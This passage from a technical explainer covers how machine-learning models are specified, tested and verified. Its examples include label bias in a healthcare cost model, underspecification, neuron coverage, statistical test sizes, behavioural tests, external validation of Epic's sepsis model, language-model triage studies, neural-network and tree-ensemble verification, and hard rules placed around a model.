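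The researchers then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group, the top 3% of patients, when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. With the new label, that group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, which matters to a health system that wants to save money. The paper's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that used recorded illnesses to swap healthier White patients for sicker Black ones. The 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve, because a real model has to predict illness in advance.

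Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

Later work turned this finding into questions for developers. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing candidate labels before building the full model. Its developers report that, in a test on the same case, 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased label.

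Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that a proxy label also changes which inputs a model should have. One of their examples is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods differ in policing but hardly in behaviour, the person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. They recommend leaving out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome. To apply this test, a developer needs some knowledge of the true outcome, which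 the records usually lack.

Some in healthcare still use cost to measure how sick patients are. An article on HIT Consultant (2026) recommends projected cost as a "practical proxy for clinical severity". Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that a new AI risk score separated patients better than Medicare's standard model, citing the higher annual cost of its high-risk group ($31,078 against $22,219). Two trade articles are not enough to show how common the practice is.

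### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with a good label and representative data, training may be able to produce several models that fit the data equally well. Suppose that in the lender's old loans, the people who had missed a payment were exactly those who had recently moved house. A model with a weight of 0.9 on the missed payment and zero on the move fits these loans exactly as well as one with the weights reversed. The two models would give the same scores on every old loan, but different scores to a new applicant who has recently moved house and never missed a payment.

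In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. To look for underspecification, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values.

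One test used ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In a closer comparison of two of the networks, their probabilities were about equally reliable for each of the four familiar camera types, but one network's were much more reliable than the other's for the new type.

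Another test used 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on hospital records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 had similar accuracy on held-out patients. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, since both largely reflect hospital routine. Accuracy fell by amounts that varied between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

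Any accurate model of the pneumonia data would tend to pick up the asthma pattern, so a reviewer who finds it in one model can expect it in the next. With underspecification, a retrained model can have a fault that its predecessor lacked, but removing the fault may not reduce accuracy. A kidney model trained without time stamps was just as accurate on held-out patients.

D'Amour and colleagues tested networks from 2020 and earlier, so their figures do not carry over to current models. But the same problem can arise whenever several different models fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that developers should test explicitly for any required behaviour that accuracy on held-out data does not guarantee.

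### Writing the specification for a triage tool

These cases suggest an order of work. For a new tool that helps emergency doctors decide which pneumonia patients can go home, the developers could settle the following points, the first five before training anything.

1. Intended use. They write down who will use the tool, at what moment and for which patients. Cooper and colleagues, for example, excluded children, patients with HIV and anyone who had been in hospital within the past week. This recovers part of the readable requirement, because a doctor or regulator can object to it without understanding the model.

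2. The decision. They state what a low score leads to, where the threshold lies and how many deaths among patients sent home would be too many. The training objective contains none of this. Writing it down gives a named person something to approve, as somebody at the lender once approved 43%.

3. The label. They write down the outcome they care about, such as death or serious complications after going home, next to the outcome in the records, such as death in hospital. Then they ask for which patients the two might differ. Doctors who knew that asthmatics went straight to intensive care could have raised the problem at this point. This step recovers a link between the purpose of the tool and what the training procedure actually fits.

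4. Excluded inputs. They list what the model may not use, with a reason for each item. For this tool the list might include the time of a blood test, which depends partly on hospital routine. A reviewer can then be as sure as with a rule base that the model does not use the input directly. Other inputs can still carry the same information, as they did in the cost model, which excluded race.

5. Data requirements. They specify which kinds of patients, hospitals and equipment the data must cover, and count the records for each. An empty row in that table is the nearest equivalent to a missing rule in ONCOCIN. They also specify how to record missing values. In the pneumonia data, a zero could mean either a normal heart rate or no measurement, and 91% of patients had a zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a fact that Caruana and colleagues discovered only from the odd shape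 of a graph.

6. Required behaviours. They write statements that a tester can check, for example that adding asthma to a patient's record never lowers the predicted risk, or that moving a blood test from morning to evening does not change the decision. Each statement recovers one rule of the kind that an expert would once have written, though the model's behaviour between those rules remains open. Because of underspecification, testers have to repeat the checks on every retrained version.

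7. Error limits by group. They set a maximum death rate among patients sent home, for asthmatics and other groups separately as well as overall. This recovers a pass-or-fail test, but a statistical one that needs a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate among asthmatics is below 1%, a hospital would need to follow about 300 of them at home without a single death, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

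## Testing a model that has no rules to cover

Four tests exercised every condition in the lender's rules. The logistic regression needs only two, because testing one approved and one declined applicant runs every line of code and both outcomes of its only comparison, with the 10% threshold. These two tests would still give full coverage if training had put a weight of −0.9 on a missed payment instead of 0.9. The model's behaviour depends on its four numbers, which code coverage does not measure.

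Boosted trees look more promising because they contain if-then conditions. If the lender trains 300 trees with eight end points each, a tester could probably reach all 2,400 with a few thousand applicants. But an applicant's score is the sum of the values at one end point in each tree, and the tests would try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

### Counting active neurons

For neural networks, researchers looked for something other than conditions to count. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*. A neuron is one of the small units that a network is built from, and it counts as active for an input if its output exceeds a chosen level t. For a set of tests,

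neuron coverage = (neurons active in at least one test) / (all neurons)

DeepXplore combined neuron coverage with a search for inputs on which several networks disagree. Unlike code coverage, neuron coverage can stay well below 100% after ordinary testing, so testers can try to raise it. A standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits reached neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks.

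High neuron coverage may not mean that a network has been tested thoroughly. Suppose a small network has one neuron that is active for high debt payments and another that is active for a missed payment, and it declines an applicant only when both are active. Testing one applicant with only high debt payments and another with only a missed payment brings neuron coverage to 100%. Both applicants get a loan, so the tests have never produced a decline.

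Experiments on real networks were discouraging too. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports finding faults in unusual cases even beyond that point. The contrast with 57.7% from 10,000 images suggests that the figure depends heavily on the network and on the choice of t. Other researchers proposed finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting the sections that the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the weak relationship described in its title, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) relays doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that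 empirical work found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the rate of misclassification on natural inputs.

Surprise coverage did better, correlating positively with error detection according to the survey. It scores how much each test input differs from the training data, divides the range of scores into buckets and counts how many buckets the tests reach. A newer measure called NLC was supposed to meet eight design requirements that all competing measures failed, but *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because its values have no upper limit and so no set of tests could reach 100%.

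Some of these measures may help testers look for faults, but testers can't use any of them to decide when to stop. A condition is in a rule base because somebody wanted it, so testing that condition also tests a requirement. This isn't true of testing an individual neuron, because nobody wrote a requirement for it.

### How many tests are enough

A tester can instead draw cases at random from the conditions of use and count failures. If the model fails on a share p of such cases, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough passes to push that probability down to 5%:

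(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 tests. If one test fails, the exercise can continue, but it requires more tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

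The number of tests needed does not depend on how complicated the model is, so 2,995 passes support the same claim about a logistic regression and a language model. Rarer failures require more tests. An emergency department that sees ten pneumonia patients a day would need more than eight years to collect 29,956 of them.

A perfect result on a small sample can still leave a high miss rate possible. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian symptom checker that recognised all 10 emergencies in the sample. By the same formula, that result rules out only miss rates above 26%.

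### How the calculation goes wrong

The formula holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Written test cases often fail to meet either condition. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, collected 960 answers from a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The 64 answers for clear emergencies came from 16 versions each of four written cases, which covered only two illnesses. Sixteen versions of one case can show whether small changes in wording affect the answer, but they do not count as sixteen independent tests.

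Wrong labels do even more damage when the target failure rate is low. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong. A perfect model would then appear to fail about 30 of 2,995 tests, so the tests could not show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Errors that the model shares with its labels are worse, because they count as passes. The medical cost model that understated how ill Black patients were would have passed any test that used cost as the label.

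A model's overall failure rate can hide a group in which it does badly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4.7% of 150 responses, but in 8% of the 50 high-risk ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. Even if a model passes every test, a small group may provide little evidence of how well it does in that group. If 2% of 2,995 test patients have asthma, passing all 60 of those cases rules out only a failure rate above 5% for patients with asthma.

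### Tests for named requirements

Random sampling gives a failure rate without saying which requirement the model has broken. *Behavioural tests* start from the requirement. They come in three types, a division that CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, set out:

- Minimum cases. The tester writes simple examples with an obvious answer. An applicant with no debts, no missed payments and a very high score should get the loan.
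- Changes that should not matter. The tester alters something irrelevant, such as the application number, and checks that the decision stays the same.
- Changes that should matter in a known direction. The tester adds a missed payment and checks that the estimated probability of default does not fall.

The last two types need no labels, because the tester compares the model's answers with each other. A lender can therefore run them on declined applicants, whose outcomes it never learns, or on a random sample. If adding a missed payment raises the estimated risk for all 2,995 applicants drawn at random, the lender can be 95% confident that the rule fails for fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants like them.

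Content moderation has a well-known set of such tests. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines 29 functions that a hate speech detector should perform, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. It provides test cases for each function, which annotators checked. Many of the tests come in contrasting pairs. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a detector should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. A harder contrast is between a hateful remark and counter-speech, in which someone quotes the remark to object to it. A list of forbidden words would block both.

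Röttger and colleagues found critical weaknesses in near-state-of-the-art transformer models (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and in two popular commercial products. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss such weaknesses because the held-out posts usually come from the same flawed datasets as the training posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, testing 27 functions in most of them. It left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages. Even a careful test suite therefore has to be rebuilt for each place it is used.

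Behavioural tests restore some of the traceability of a rule base, because each failure points to a written requirement. But they don't show how often that failure will occur in use, and they cover only the requirements that somebody thought of.

The most persuasive part of the ChatGPT Health study used the same approach for triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. In borderline cases, such remarks raised the share of answers with a changed urgency level from 3.3% to 13.3%, though most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable. Race had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the data are compatible with the chatbot underestimating urgency for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage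 points less often to 14 points more often than for White patients.

The clearest failure was obvious without statistical analysis. A 27-year-old patient wrote about having thought of taking a lot of pills. The chatbot showed a crisis-line banner for all 16 versions of this message. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to the danger, it showed the banner for none of the 16.

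### A sepsis model in other people's hospitals

*External validation* means testing a model at sites that had no part in building it. The best-known case in medicine is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression. Epic's own studies at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

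University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised frequent false alarms.

Epic disputed the study, partly over how sepsis cases were labeled. Epic had used billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The meta-analysis supports the Michigan result, with a pooled value of 0.65 across three external studies covering 922,754 patients or stays.

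Epic released a second version in 2022. It is built from boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It beat the old version on every measure at every site, and at three of the four sites its AUROC matched or exceeded what Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86). The researchers compared the sites at the score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

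| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The most useful result for anyone installing the model is that the threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, even though the AUROC looks respectable at both. AUROC measures only ranking, so a hospital cannot use it to work out its threshold or number of alarms.

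The share of true alarms is low mostly because sepsis is rare. Of 1,000 encounters in the Michigan test, about 41 involved sepsis. The model caught 25 of these, but it also raised 163 false alarms by flagging 17% of the other 959.

Epic advises against using the scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the last row leaves out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

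The labels are much better than billing codes but still depend on what doctors did. A patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the test could not detect a case that both the model and the doctors overlooked. Alerts might also have prompted doctors to order more cultures, which would have made the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no rise in the recorded rate of sepsis, which makes this less likely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

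By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### How well triage systems do

*Under-triage* assigns a patient less urgency than the case needs, which can be fatal. *Over-triage* assigns more than the case needs, which crowds emergency rooms.

Some evidence on rule-based symptom checkers comes from real patients. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed prospective studies of automated triage in primary care and found only four that met their criteria. All four tested tools that used rules or decision trees, not machine learning. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies defined these errors differently. The Finnish study that reported 17.2% under-triage classed only 2.4% of its triage results as unsafe.

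Learned models for hospital emergency departments have more studies behind them. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults and found an AUROC of 0.874. In four direct comparisons, models beat conventional triage by 0.065 to 0.120. Few of the studies tested their models externally or reported errors at a working threshold, so a hospital could easily repeat what happened with the first sepsis model.

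In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the records of 39,375 real cases from a Greek hospital and compared the answers with the urgency that emergency physicians had assigned. The best agreement was 0.467 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models tended to over-triage. The physicians had seen the patients, while the models had only the written records. The researchers also discarded between 2.1% and 9.6% of each model's answers as invalid, for example for naming clinics that did not exist. In a working emergency department, those answers would be failures. All seven models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

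Newer evaluations mostly use written cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues drew the most attention by finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. All 128 of its answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke were correct, and 28 of its 33 errors concerned asthma attacks. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other language models the standard version of the same four emergencies. The models under-triaged 17% with the original prompt, under which they had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the reworded cases with a letter, it was 21%.

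| Evaluation | Cases | Compared with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish rule-based tool, in Alamoudi and colleagues | 877 patients | nurses | 17.2% | 29% |
| ChatGPT Health, in Ramaswamy and colleagues | 60 written cases, 16 versions each | three physicians | 33 of 64 answers to emergencies | 83 of 128 answers to nonurgent cases |
| Six language models, in Fraile Navarro and colleagues | the same four emergencies, one version each | the same physicians | 17% to 50%, depending on format | impossible in emergencies |

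The free-text "errors" look less alarming when read in full. All of them advised seeing a doctor soon, which the judges who converted the text to letters recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours". For one diabetic emergency, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high. An emergency physician who audited a sample of answers disagreed with the original label for the asthma case, so part of the 52% may be due to a disputed label.

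This does not clear ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. Their experiment also cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. In another experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. Three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of answers when they had to choose a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely. A single test format is therefore not enough. The tester should use the format patients will use, including follow-up questions if the system can ask them.

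A model's stated confidence cannot replace such tests. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' ratings came with high stated confidence, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

Models that output a probability for each urgency level are easier to test, because a hospital can set a threshold and measure the errors on either side. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, evaluated 16 such models. The best got 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases right. On 10,000 real cases, the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%, though the model is not necessarily wrong when the two disagree. With the error margin set at 5%, the best model could determine for about half of users whether they had an emergency, leaving the rest for further questions.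 Bontrup concludes that these models could shorten a symptom assessment but should not replace the triage software.

### A test plan for the pneumonia tool

The plan below turns the specification for the pneumonia tool into tests. The sample sizes come from the formula above, with 95% confidence throughout.

| Test | Passing result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors who cannot see the tool's scores recheck a random sample of recorded outcomes | No errors in 299 records | Fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong |
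| The tool scores every new pneumonia patient, but doctors do not see the scores | At most 4 deaths among 1,000 patients rated low-risk | Under current hospital care, fewer than 1% of low-risk patients die |
| Testers add asthma to randomly drawn patient records | The predicted risk does not fall in any of 2,995 records | The tool breaks this requirement for fewer than 1 in 1,000 such patients |
| Testers move the time of each blood test from morning to evening | The decision stays the same in all 2,995 records | The same, for this requirement |
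| Doctors write 50 simple cases of severe pneumonia | The tool rates none of them low-risk | The tool handles these 50 cases; no failure rate follows |
| Low-risk patients go home, with daily check-ups | No deaths among 299 patients, and none among 299 with asthma | Fewer than 1% of each group die after going home |

A tool that had learned the misleading asthma pattern would pass the second test, because asthmatics still go straight to intensive care during it. The third test would expose the mistake without putting anyone at risk, so it has to come before any patient goes home on the tool's advice.

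The hospital also has to set the threshold before the second test. If it picks the threshold that works best on those 1,000 patients, the result will overstate how well the tool performs on the next 1,000. A second hospital can reuse the 50 written cases, but it has to choose its own threshold and repeat the tests on its own patients.

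## Proving properties of a model and enclosing it in rules

A random sample of applications can show that adding a missed payment rarely lowers the estimated risk, but it can't show that this never happens. A proof covers every applicant in a stated range, including kinds of applicant the sample missed. For the lender's logistic regression, the proof takes one line. A missed payment adds 0.9 to the weighted sum whatever the other inputs are, and a higher sum always means a higher estimated risk.

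Boosted trees and neural networks have no single weight that shows whether the model has a given property. Proving that it does usually takes a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove or refute such claims about a model.

### Proofs about neural networks

A verifier takes the network, a range for each input and a property that the output must have. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Each neuron is either on or off, and once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the remaining calculation is simple arithmetic.

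One method is to search for a counterexample, an input for which the model violates the property. The verifier writes each neuron as a constraint with two alternatives, adds the constraint that the property is false, and looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints. If there is none, the property holds over the whole input range.

The other method is to calculate bounds on the output. Suppose part of a fraud model has two inputs between 0 and 1: a, the share of this week's card spending that took place abroad, and b, the share in a typical week. It has two neurons:

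h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

score = h₁ + h₂

The bank blocks a payment at a score of 1.5, and it wants proof that these two inputs can never cause a block by themselves.

*Interval bounds* carry the ranges through the network one step at a time. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does h₂, so the score lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove that the score stays below 1.5.

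In fact the score never exceeds 1. The first neuron reaches 1 only if a is 1 and b is 0, and the second only if a is 0 and b is 1. The interval calculation adds these two maximums even though they cannot occur together. Any property proved with loose bounds like these is true, but the bounds can be too loose to prove some true properties.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes it. If a is at least b, the second neuron is off and the score is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first neuron is off and the score is also at most 1, so the property holds in both cases. However, n neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off, which for 300 neurons is more than 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

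Verifiers do much better than that in practice. The best ones express each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the inputs, which keeps track of links like the one between h₁ and h₂. They split the problem into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on some of those problems.

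| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming predictions | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

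The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified them, some problems took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties of a model. The transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than the large image classifier, but they contain more complicated operations, and the team that proposed these problems had removed the easy ones. Language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters, so proofs about their overall behaviour are still far from possible.

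Verifiers can also be wrong. One tool marked all 200 transformer problems as proved, 77 more than the winner. Nobody can tell from the competition whether it was right, because the proposers had removed problems with known counterexamples. The same tool gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The organisers would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs that others can check without trusting the tool. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which a running network does not use.

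### Proofs about boosted trees

A single decision tree is easy to verify. It sorts applicants into groups and gives each group one value, so a verifier can check the groups one by one.

In a boosted model, the verifier has to consider combinations of end points, one from each tree. Three trees with eight end points each have at most 512 combinations. The lender's 300 trees have up to 8^300, a number with 271 digits. Many of these are impossible, because no applicant can have an income below 30,000 in one tree and above 50,000 in another, and verifiers save a lot of work by ruling them out. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) notes that the general problem is still NP-complete. The paper's method calculates bounds instead of an exact answer, and the bounds were tight for models with hundreds of deep trees.

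A bound is often enough to verify a property. If the lender wants to know whether a change of address can ever raise the estimated risk by more than two percentage points, an upper bound of 1.6 points on the increase shows that it cannot. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes a verifier that handles many kinds of property and gives upper and lower bounds whenever the user stops it.

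When a verifier refutes a property, it may produce just one counterexample. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that a single counterexample gives little insight into where else the property fails. The lender would still need a random sample to estimate how many applicants the failure affects.

### Building a property into the trees

For some properties, the lender can avoid this search by training a model that cannot break them. A *monotonic constraint* guarantees that raising one input, with the others fixed, never moves the score in the forbidden direction. For example, the model's score measures the risk of default, so if the lender wants higher income never to lower the chance of approval, higher income must never raise the score.

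Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for boosted trees, enforce such constraints in two ways while they grow each tree.

1. They restrict the splits. Suppose the best values for a split at an income of 40,000 are 0.3 for applicants below it and −0.1 for those above. This is allowed, because the score falls as income rises. If the values were the other way round, the program would reject the split.
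2. They limit the values further down the tree. The program can take the midpoint of the two values, 0.1, as a boundary. Every later end point on the low-income side must then be at least 0.1, and every one on the high-income side at most 0.1.

The second step is needed because a later split could undo the first. The program might divide the high-income group by payment history and give a score of 0.5 to those who missed a payment. An applicant who missed a payment would then score 0.3 at an income of 39,000 and 0.5 at 41,000. The limit reduces the 0.5 to 0.1.

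If higher income never raises any tree's output, it cannot raise the sum of the outputs. The guarantee therefore covers every possible applicant, provided the software works correctly. But it holds only when the other inputs stay fixed. A pay rise also lowers debt payments as a share of income, so the lender needs a constraint on that input too.

Constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev compared models with and without constraints on five public credit datasets, using three programs. The constraints lowered the AUC by anywhere from almost nothing to 2.9%. The losses of 2% to 3% came from smaller datasets with constraints on many inputs. On large datasets the loss was typically below 0.2%, so a large retail lender would lose very little accuracy.

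### Classifiers that resist cheap tricks

Fraudsters and spammers change their behaviour to get past a model, so a test on last year's cases says little about next year's. Many proofs about neural networks cover only small changes to particular test cases. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, wanted guarantees for every possible input. They trained a model to detect spam accounts on Twitter with five such properties:

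- Some inputs can move the score in only one direction. For example, more followers never make an account look more suspicious.
- Changing any one cheap feature, such as the number of tweets, moves the score by no more than a fixed amount.
- If the model is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing one cheap feature does not clear it.
- Changing several closely related cheap features does not clear it either.
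- Small changes to all the features at once have only a small effect.

The researchers had to decide which features are cheap to change, so they studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. They therefore treated name length as cheap to change only for names of at least five characters.

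Their training method adds one tree at a time. After each addition, a verifier looks for a pair of accounts that breaks one of the properties. The program then adjusts the model so that this pair complies, and repeats the search until the verifier finds no more violations. The method is not guaranteed to succeed, but it worked for all 15 models they trained.

| Model | Spam accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Properties proved |
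|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 87.0% | 2.3% | 0 of 5 |
| Boosted trees with monotonic constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% | 1 of 5 |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 81.6% | 2.4% | 5 of 5 |

Enforcing the full set of properties lowered detection by 5.4 percentage points. These accounts date from before any spammer could react to the model, so the table shows how much detection was lost but not how much evasion the properties would prevent. Training took a median of 29 hours on this dataset, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) instead prunes an ordinary model into a form that a verifier can check efficiently.

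### Hard rules outside the model

A lender can also leave the model alone and restrict what the surrounding software does with its output. Suppose it puts these rules around its logistic regression:

1. If a value is missing or impossible, such as a credit score of 0, send the application to a loan officer.
2. If debt payments exceed 43% of income, decline.
3. If the applicant missed a payment and has a score below 620, send the application to a loan officer.
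4. Otherwise, approve if the model's default probability is at most 10%.

The second rule is a veto. The first and third are fallbacks for cases where the lender has little reason to trust the model, such as applicants whom the old policy always declined. The four applicants from the start now get these results:

| Debt payments, % of income | Missed payment | Credit score | Default probability | Result | Decided by |
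|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | yes | 640 | 9.5% | approve | model |
| 44 | no | 760 | 1.5% | decline | veto |
| 42 | yes | 625 | 11.4% | decline | model |
| 20 | yes | 610 | 4.7% | loan officer | fallback |

The software can never approve anyone whose recorded debt payments exceed 43% of income. A reviewer can prove this from the rules alone, and it stays true if the lender retrains the model or replaces it with a neural network. The old testing methods work again for this part of the system.

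The model still decides everyone else's application. If a fault made it give every applicant a default probability of 50%, it would decline them all without breaking any of the rules. The veto also relies on recorded figures, so it doesn't protect against an income that someone typed in wrongly. And it denies the applicant with the 760 score a loan, even though the model gave that applicant a very low probability of default.

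Rules around the model can also interfere with a guarantee inside it. If the lender sends applicants with unusually high incomes to a loan officer because the training data contain few of them, a higher income can prevent automatic approval despite the model's monotonic constraint.

Choosing a fallback is harder in medicine. A hospital could cap a model's recommended drug dose at a maximum for the patient's weight. The cap would not prevent doses that are too low, and withholding the drug may also be dangerous.

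Engineers have long used this arrangement in aircraft and spacecraft. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex, unverified component runs the system until it approaches a safety limit, and then a simpler, verified component takes over. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system for engineering and space operations that applies the idea to learned models by checking every consequential action against hard limits before carrying it out. They argue that a model's own confidence cannot replace this check, because the model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen. The lender's third rule does not rely on the model's confidence, since it depends on the application and not on the model's output.

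### Checking a language model's answers with logic

Outer rules are easy to apply to a number such as a default probability. A language model's answer is text, so software has to convert it into a checkable form before applying a rule. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a tool for this. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow an organisation's rules.

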